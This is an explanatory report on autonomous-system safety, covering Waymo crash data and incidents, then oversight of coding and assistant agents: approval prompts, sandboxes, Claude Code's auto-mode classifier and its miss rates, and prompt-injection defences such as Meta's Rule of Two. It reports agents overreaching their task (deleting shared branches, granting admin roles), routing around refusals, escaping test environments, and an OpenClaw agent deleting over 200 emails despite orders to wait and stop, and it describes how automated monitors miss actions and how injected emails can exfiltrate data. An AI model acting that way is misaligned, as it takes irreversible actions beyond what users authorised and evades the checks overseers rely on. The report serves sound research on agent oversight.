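Waymo's latest figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

| Result of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
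|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. They imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less common for Waymo's cars.

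Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human rate towards the parts of each county where its cars drive most. A national average would be misleading because the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

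Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the other two rates in the table, which probably understates its advantage there.

The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. An independent comparison, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also favours Waymo. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than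 human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

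Small samples can also make Waymo look safer than it is. Its cars had no crashes causing serious injury or death in Atlanta, which its charts show as a 100 percent reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none.

### What the figures leave out

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in places with almost no snow. It doesn't show how the cars would do on rural roads, in a Minnesota winter or on freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles to make a comparison. The crash rates also depend on when Waymo chooses not to drive. If it suspends service during a storm, its cars have no crashes, while other people's crashes that day still count towards the human average. Such suspensions are probably too rare to change the overall result much.

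Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they might not show it if a new version made one kind of mistake more often.

Crash rates leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Waymo also counts only crashes in which its car made contact with something. This keeps the comparison fair, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't hit, but it excludes one of the most dramatic crashes in which a Waymo has played a part.

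### When stopping is the mistake

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had not approved the car for freeways, so the car stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the pickup's passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

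The routing error took the car outside its permitted domain, and the fallback made the situation worse. The car stopped to comply with its domain limit, although driving on to the next exit would probably have been safer. Something similar happened in Miami in March 2026. A passenger wrote that roadworks had brought the car to the edge of its geofence, where it braked hard and blocked a highway on-ramp diagonally. No one hit the car in the 45 minutes before a tow truck took it away.

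Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers seemed to be responsible for most of them. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where Waymo might share the blame, the car had usually been too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place or staying there too long.

No simple rule can settle what a car should do after a crash, because it may need to stay still or to move, and it has to determine which. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In Arizona in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

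Stopping is also riskier when many cars do it at once. A fleet running the same software can block dozens of junctions when traffic lights fail, whereas a human driver who panics usually blocks only one. In December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. In Wuhan in April 2026, cars run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over the city, including on freeways, apparently causing several crashes.

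### School buses

In the United States, drivers must normally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars, after stopping for school buses, began driving past them too soon. Waymo explains how this happened in another of its filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

1. Waymo had long ago designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses.
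2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, while children might still have been crossing.

The problem appeared only when the new predictions brought individually reasonable rules into conflict. The problem occurred on ordinary streets well inside the geofence. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

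Austin's school district had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson (2026). The restriction would have narrowed the domain while engineers worked on the software. It would have protected the places where children were most concentrated, though not the residential streets far from any school where buses also stop.

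Waymo's cars continued to pass buses after the correction. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that one passed another Austin bus on 25 March 2026. On 6 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the correction. The correction may still have helped, because the period before it lasted about two months and the period after it nearly a year. But the later violations show that Waymo had not removed the fault, or that the cars also passed buses for other reasons.

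### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. EDPS describes systems that similarly register uncertainty and carry on.

Waymo had not finished a software fix, so it restricted driving on roads likely to flood. The restriction failed within weeks, when another empty Waymo reached a flooded road during heavy rain in Atlanta in May, although Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying that this one stopped. Waymo then suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of the weather, according to SFist (2026). Such a restriction is hard to set in advance, because forecasters can predict a dangerous afternoon in a city without being able to predict which street will flood.

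Roadworks have caused more trouble. Hans and Walter consider temporary changes such as construction sites the major challenge for driverless systems, because their layout is so hard to predict. A freeway may be well mapped and approved, and still have cones across two lanes on a given night. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the first incidents, and more followed in the autumn:

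| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Stopped freeway service, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June |
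| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway service in every city and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

In May the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo's summer update was supposed to correct both faults. Better advance information about closures could help, but the cars drove into the Phoenix closures even though those were planned. Some events also can't be mapped in advance, as in November, when a Waymo tried to get past California police who were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic.

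Nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from California's freeways from 11 November. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in the other states. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company was still working on a fix at the end of November. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it has returned to human review on the roads where it stopped driverless service.

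### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, the car can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who sees what is happening and gives advice. The agent doesn't drive, and Futurism quotes Waymo as saying that the software can use or reject the advice. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, summarised by Particle News, the company said that agents don't passively monitor the cars' video, and that the software resolves most of its own requests before anyone answers.

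In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. The November recall covered nearly 4,500 vehicles, so if Waymo had hired no more agents since February, there would now be about one for every 64 cars.

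Remote assistance can work well after something has gone wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Another agent in Michigan is known to have made a mistake the same month. A Waymo in Austin had correctly stopped for a school bus and sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No" after another vehicle had driven past the bus. The Waymo then drove on, although the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the agent wasn't the only one who got it wrong. The agent's answer restarted a car that the software had stopped, though a single case doesn't give an error rate.

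Agents also can't correct a mistake if the software doesn't request help. If the software fails to detect a construction zone, for example, nothing triggers a request to confirm it. Suppose the software requests help in half of the cases it would otherwise get wrong, and agents answer correctly nine times out of ten. They would then prevent 45 percent of the errors, and only 50 percent even if they always answered correctly.

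Hans and Walter also point out that if an agent can only give advice, the car must stop before it can get help, which is dangerous on a freeway. A remote driver could take over while the car was moving, but would need a fast and stable connection. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, so he has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the US 101 crash supports the concern about stopping.

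Senator Markey wants NHTSA to investigate remote operations across the industry. His office argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a safety driver. One such safeguard would alert remote agents even when a car has not requested help. On one day in May, seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. If the first had set off an alarm when it passed between the cones, staff might have been able to remove that stretch from the map before the others arrived.

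## Coding agents: approval prompts, sandboxes and automated review

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Waymo's cars contact a person when their software cannot resolve a situation, but according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default was at first to ask for approval before every edit and command, so nobody could give it a large task and walk away.

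Anthropic has added two ways to run the agent with fewer interruptions. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, and the agent works freely within those limits. In auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place. Interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

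### One request under three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." Branches are separate lines of work on a program's code, which developers keep on their own computers and teams share on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If so, this was overreach, because it went beyond what the task authorized.

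With approval prompts, Claude Code can list the branches without asking, because listing changes nothing. It then shows the deletion command and waits for approval. The developer knows best what the request meant, but the prompt shows only the text of the command, not its effects. The developer may have to look up which branches match the pattern and whether a colleague still needs them, but can also approve the command in a second without checking.

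A sandbox restricts where a command can act, whatever its purpose. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, change files only in the project folder, and connect only to internet domains the user has approved. Deleting branches on the developer's machine changes files in the project folder, so it needs no prompt. Deleting them on the server requires a connection, which the sandbox allows if the developer has already approved the server's domain, perhaps to download code. The network filter checks the domain's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from a deletion.

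Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a more specific limit in the online version of Claude Code. A filter checks each exchange with the code server and lets the agent send changes only to the branch set up for the task. The filter should stop the deletion, but engineers had to design it for this one kind of operation.

In auto mode, Claude Code handles an action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, such as one that always forbids a particular command.
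2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. It sends most other actions, including the deletion, to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts.

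The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. In the case of the deleted branches, the classifier would receive a vague request and an irreversible command, but would have no information about who owned the branches. Anthropic says it would block the command.

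The arrangements compare differently on other incidents, taken from the same log and from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

| What the agent tried | What the developer could judge from a prompt | Effect of a sandbox | Reason auto mode blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to "cancel my job," it chose the job with the closest name | Whether the name is right | None, if the user has approved the server | The user never named that job, and someone else might own it |
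| Asked for read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control | Whether the role is too powerful, if the developer knows the roles | None, if the user has approved the cloud service | The role goes far beyond the request |
| It prepared to post a script on a public site to get help with debugging | Whether the script is confidential | Stops it, unless the user has approved the site | The contents may be confidential |

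The sandbox works well only in the last case, where the harm depends on where the data goes. In the other two, the agent has a legitimate reason to use the service but does the wrong thing there. A team can use a sandbox and auto mode together. The agent then names the domains each command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command.

### What a 93 percent acceptance rate shows

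When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, but the rates alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts concern overreaching actions, and two reviewers each refuse 70 prompts. The first refuses all 20 and 50 harmless ones. The second refuses 70 at random, and so catches one or two of the 20. Both accept 93 percent of prompts, but the first catches all the overreaching actions and the second catches about 7 percent of them.

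Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disagreement over how to do the work.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

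The catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't explain why five testers in six missed the command near the start. The code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic, which ran the study, also had a product to promote. Even so, a catch rate this low for clearly dangerous commands is much stronger evidence of poor review than the acceptance rate.

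The testers would have added little to auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too, much as darkness weakened both of Ford's safeguards.

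Many developers weren't reviewing individual actions anyway. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Auto mode would add a safeguard to those sessions, but a developer who reads every command carefully might lose one by switching to it.

### How well the automated reviewer works

Anthropic tested the original classifier on three sets of actions:

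| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4 percent |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed 17 percent |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7 percent |

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check, designed to be cautious, blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. Anything it flags goes to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. Adding the second check cut needless blocks to about a twentieth of their earlier rate but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic could have used the first check alone, which would have caught more overreaching actions but blocked about one harmless action in 12.

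The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. That interval accounts for chance but not for how the cases were selected. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. The block rate for ordinary actions is much more certain because it is based on about 40 blocks in 10,000 actions, though it too comes from the work of Anthropic's own employees.

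Most blocks can be mistakes even if the classifier rarely blocks a harmless action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreach. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overreaching ones and block 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Sending every blocked action to a person would risk approval fatigue. In auto mode, blocked actions go back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job.

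In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. It might treat "clean up the PR," a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. It might also give too much weight to the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

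An outside test suggests that ambiguous requests often cause the reviewers' errors. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 128 tasks from a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that its agent proposed and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. The equivalent reviewers in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code missed 93 and 80 percent of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

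These rates are much worse than Anthropic's, but they measure something different. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known those rules, although a cautious one could have asked. The rates are also imprecise because the samples are small. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

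Yang and colleagues then added a description of the operating domain to each request, stating whose files the agent could change and in which part of the system. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67 to 8 percent and its needless blocks from 42 to 2 percent. The agents improved even more than the reviewers. When all three products repeated the tasks with these descriptions included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. However, the descriptions were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and busy developers would leave things out.

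A developer can state such limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to keep changes off the server. The classifier then blocks matching actions, but Anthropic warns that the message may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A saved rule forbidding the command isn't lost this way.

Stated limits are also of little use if the reviewer can't tell what an action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name may appear only in earlier search results. In a common test of several models, with the limits stated, reviewers missed 60 percent of out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4 percent with them. Anthropic withholds such results from its classifier to keep hostile text away from it, and found that including them together with the agent's explanations made the classifier worse at catching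 overreach. The findings are compatible because, in the common test, the extra information reduced misses only when the request stated the limits, which told the reviewer that ownership mattered.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among the sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but people who choose different modes may do different work, and a model graded the sessions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

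### What went wrong in 290 cases

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied how agents damage or leak files outside the laboratory, using 290 public reports about 13 coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Most reports came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

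The researchers read 100 reports to work out a set of causes. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. A report could be given several causes. The model made a mistake in 168 reports, and the software around it failed to prevent harm in 218.

User review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often by switching on what programmers call "YOLO mode," in which the agent never asks for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. At least six reports involved both. Most of these cases therefore involved users who had given up on review, rather than users who read a request and misjudged it. But users have a reason to switch prompts off when they are frequent and hard to understand. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested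 approval for a multi-line script. A short command can be just as hard to understand if it runs a program whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, in two opposite ways. Some sandboxes were too strict and blocked legitimate work such as running tests or building a program. The agent would then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off. Other sandboxes left valuable files exposed, because an agent can delete a project it is allowed to edit or leak a password it can read. Technical boundaries can also fail, and agents at leading AI laboratories have escaped their test environments.

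A sandbox can still make review more manageable. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its own use, though this figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. If people's attention falls as prompts accumulate, as it did among the paid testers, they may look more closely at the few that remain.

In the 290 reports, 40 percent of the harmful cases with a known outcome involved a loss that the user could not fully recover. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They also can't be used to rank the products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, more than any other agent, but this may only reflect how many people use it.

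### Undoing changes instead of approving them

Zhong and colleagues argue that people should review what an agent has done to their files, while they can still reverse it, rather than commands whose effects they can't predict. They built a system called YoloFS that sits between the agent and the computer's stored files:

1. When the agent edits, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched. The agent continues working with the changed version.
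2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
3. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Reading a file is different because an agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS still asks for approval before the agent opens files in a sensitive place. Each request covers a particular file or folder, and the user can save the answer as a rule for every later command.

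The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a program meant to tidy the code's layout had also deleted two documentation files. In the remaining three, the agent accepted the damage as normal. For example, it saw that a script had deleted the source code after copying it elsewhere, and took this to be part of the job. The originals were still safe, but only a user who noticed the problem would have kept them. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many users would notice.

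On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. After a long session, the user might face hundreds of changes at once and skim them as people skim approval prompts. The list of changes would at least describe real effects, and the agent would not have to wait while someone read it.

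Claude Code already relies partly on reversibility. Auto mode lets the agent edit most project files without review because developers normally use version control, which stores earlier versions of their work. Zhong and colleagues point out that version control usually misses files outside the project and any the developer has told it to ignore. In their study, 42 percent of the harmful cases reached beyond the project.

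Undo covers fewer harms than approval. YoloFS could restore branches that the agent deleted from the developer's own computer, but not the shared ones on the server. Leaks of secrets, which cannot be undone, made up 17 percent of the harmful cases. Undo also requires someone to notice the damage in time. Most users in the reports noticed at once, but about one in six found out later or not at all.

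### How practitioners decide

Developers already apply some of this reasoning when they answer prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

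About 77 percent of respondents check a request more carefully if it would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so if the request is unexpected. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read than make changes, and 82 percent are more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrative control of a computer.

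This is a sensible way to use limited attention if people do what they describe. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through the researchers' professional contacts and social media. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than we would expect if half of them had been reading carefully. The two groups differed, and a person can read a command without understanding it, but the gap is a reason to trust measured catch rates more than reviewers' own accounts.

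Half of practitioners set limits before the agent starts, and 52 percent check the result once it has finished. Some interviewees also consider whether they could recover from a mistake. One was wary of letting an agent delete anything and also kept backups. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each prompt should show whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings for permanent actions. A developer could then quickly approve a deletion on their own machine but stop to think about one on the server.

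They also warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 20 times may be tired or facing a deadline, so a system that learned from those clicks would copy the reviewer's bad habits. Anthropic's classifier made a similar mistake when it treated one earlier approval as consent to a new action.

Refusals are ambiguous too. After one interviewee denied several requests, the agent stopped asking and took another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for another route, and auto mode depends on it. But when a developer denies access to a password file, a prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" doesn't record whether the agent should avoid just that file or any approach that needs the password.

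## Personal assistants: a rule that accepts either strategy, and a test with users

A personal assistant agent works in someone's email, calendar and shopping accounts much as a coding agent works in a project's files. Its user usually isn't a programmer, and strangers write much of what it reads. Reading their text exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent's language model follows them as if they came from the user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models and sets out a rule for building agents despite it.

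The rule concerns three properties an agent can have:

- it processes untrusted input, such as email from strangers;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have any two of these properties within one session, a stretch of work in which the model keeps what it has read. If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation." A developer can therefore satisfy the rule by restricting the agent or by having someone review its actions. The worst attacks depend on all three properties, because hostile text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to have access to something valuable and be able to send or alter it.

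### An email assistant with one property removed

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message telling the assistant to collect the user's private email and forward it. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the user loses something different each time.

| Property removed | How the developer removes it | Why the attack fails | What the user loses |
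|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from anyone new, such as a first-time customer |
| Private data | The agent works in a test environment without the real inbox | It has nothing worth stealing | Almost everything |
| Outside communication | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | It can't send the stolen mail to the attacker | Instant replies to strangers |

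A message from a trusted sender can also contain hostile text, since a friend can forward it unknowingly or lose control of an account. The last design looks the most practical. It uses both strategies, letting the assistant write freely to a list of recipients and requiring review of drafts to everyone else. The reviewer's job is easier than a developer's, because anyone who reads a draft can see if it contains private mail addressed to a stranger.

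Meta's hypothetical travel assistant works similarly. It reads the open web and has access to the user's private details, so a person must confirm every booking or payment. It can also open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. Otherwise an attacker could get it to put private details into an address and leak them by opening the page.

An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. It might search the internet without access to private data, then gain that access and lose the ability to communicate externally. The switch must be permanent because hostile text from the internet may still be in the model's memory.

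### Whether useful assistants need all three

One objection is that most useful assistants need all three properties. An assistant that answers a stranger's request for a meeting has to read the stranger's email, look at the user's calendar and send a reply. If ordinary work keeps requiring all three, the rule amounts to asking a person to approve everything, which causes approval fatigue. Meta partly agrees. It expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background jobs in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and it warns that users may confirm actions blindly.

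One reply is that a job can need all three properties without every step needing approval. The assistant can read mail and check the calendar unattended, and ask for approval only before it writes to a stranger. Another is that the reviewer doesn't have to be a person, and Meta is researching agents that oversee other agents. But Anthropic's automated reviewer is hard to call reliable, because it missed 17 percent of real overreaching actions in the company's own test.

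How much the first reply helps depends on how many steps still need a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, propose a way to measure this. Their agents use information-flow control, which tracks where data came from:

1. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. The user's request is trusted, and an outsider's email is not.
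2. Anything the model derives from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive of their labels. A plan based partly on an untrusted email is therefore untrusted.
3. Before an action with consequences, the software checks the labels. It allows the action if the decision to take it rests only on trusted data. It can also allow the agent to send data if all the recipients already have permission to read it.
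4. If the action fails the check, the software asks the user.

The researchers count the approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, and calculate the share of tasks it completes with no more than a given number of approvals. Suppose an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks alone, finishes 20 more with one approval each, and does not finish the rest. It needs 20 approvals in total, and completes 60 percent of tasks with none and 80 percent with at most one.

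They tested four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. These are the average results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Checks labels and asks only if the check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work | 18.8 | 50.1% |
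| Also tells that model the rules, so it can plan around them | About 17 | 59.1% |

Hiding the text helps because an agent can often handle a message without letting the planning model read it, as when it forwards an email. In a second benchmark, the agents only had to comment on web posts or vote for them, so the last design never had to read the posts and needed no approvals. No attack on it succeeded, while attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and website.

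The last design can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of ten times, and the agent does all ten. But if a user vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction, they have approved that instruction too.

These figures measure only protection against attacks. If the agent misunderstands a trusted request, its mistaken action passes the check. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that their method can replace human approval for security but not in general. They counted approvals during runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant each one. The models they tested are now old, so current agents might complete more of the tasks.

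The labels may be the biggest obstacle. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products available in April 2026. Sixteen had boundaries on what the agent could reach, 15 had approval during work and 14 had written policies, but none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. Wang and colleagues believe such labeling fits badly with how users think about their data.

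### The deleted inbox

Many of the written policies in that survey are ordinary sentences that the agent's own model has to interpret and obey. Wang and colleagues consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave." In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, saw such a promise fail.

Yue tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, and then connected it to her real one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue's instant messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

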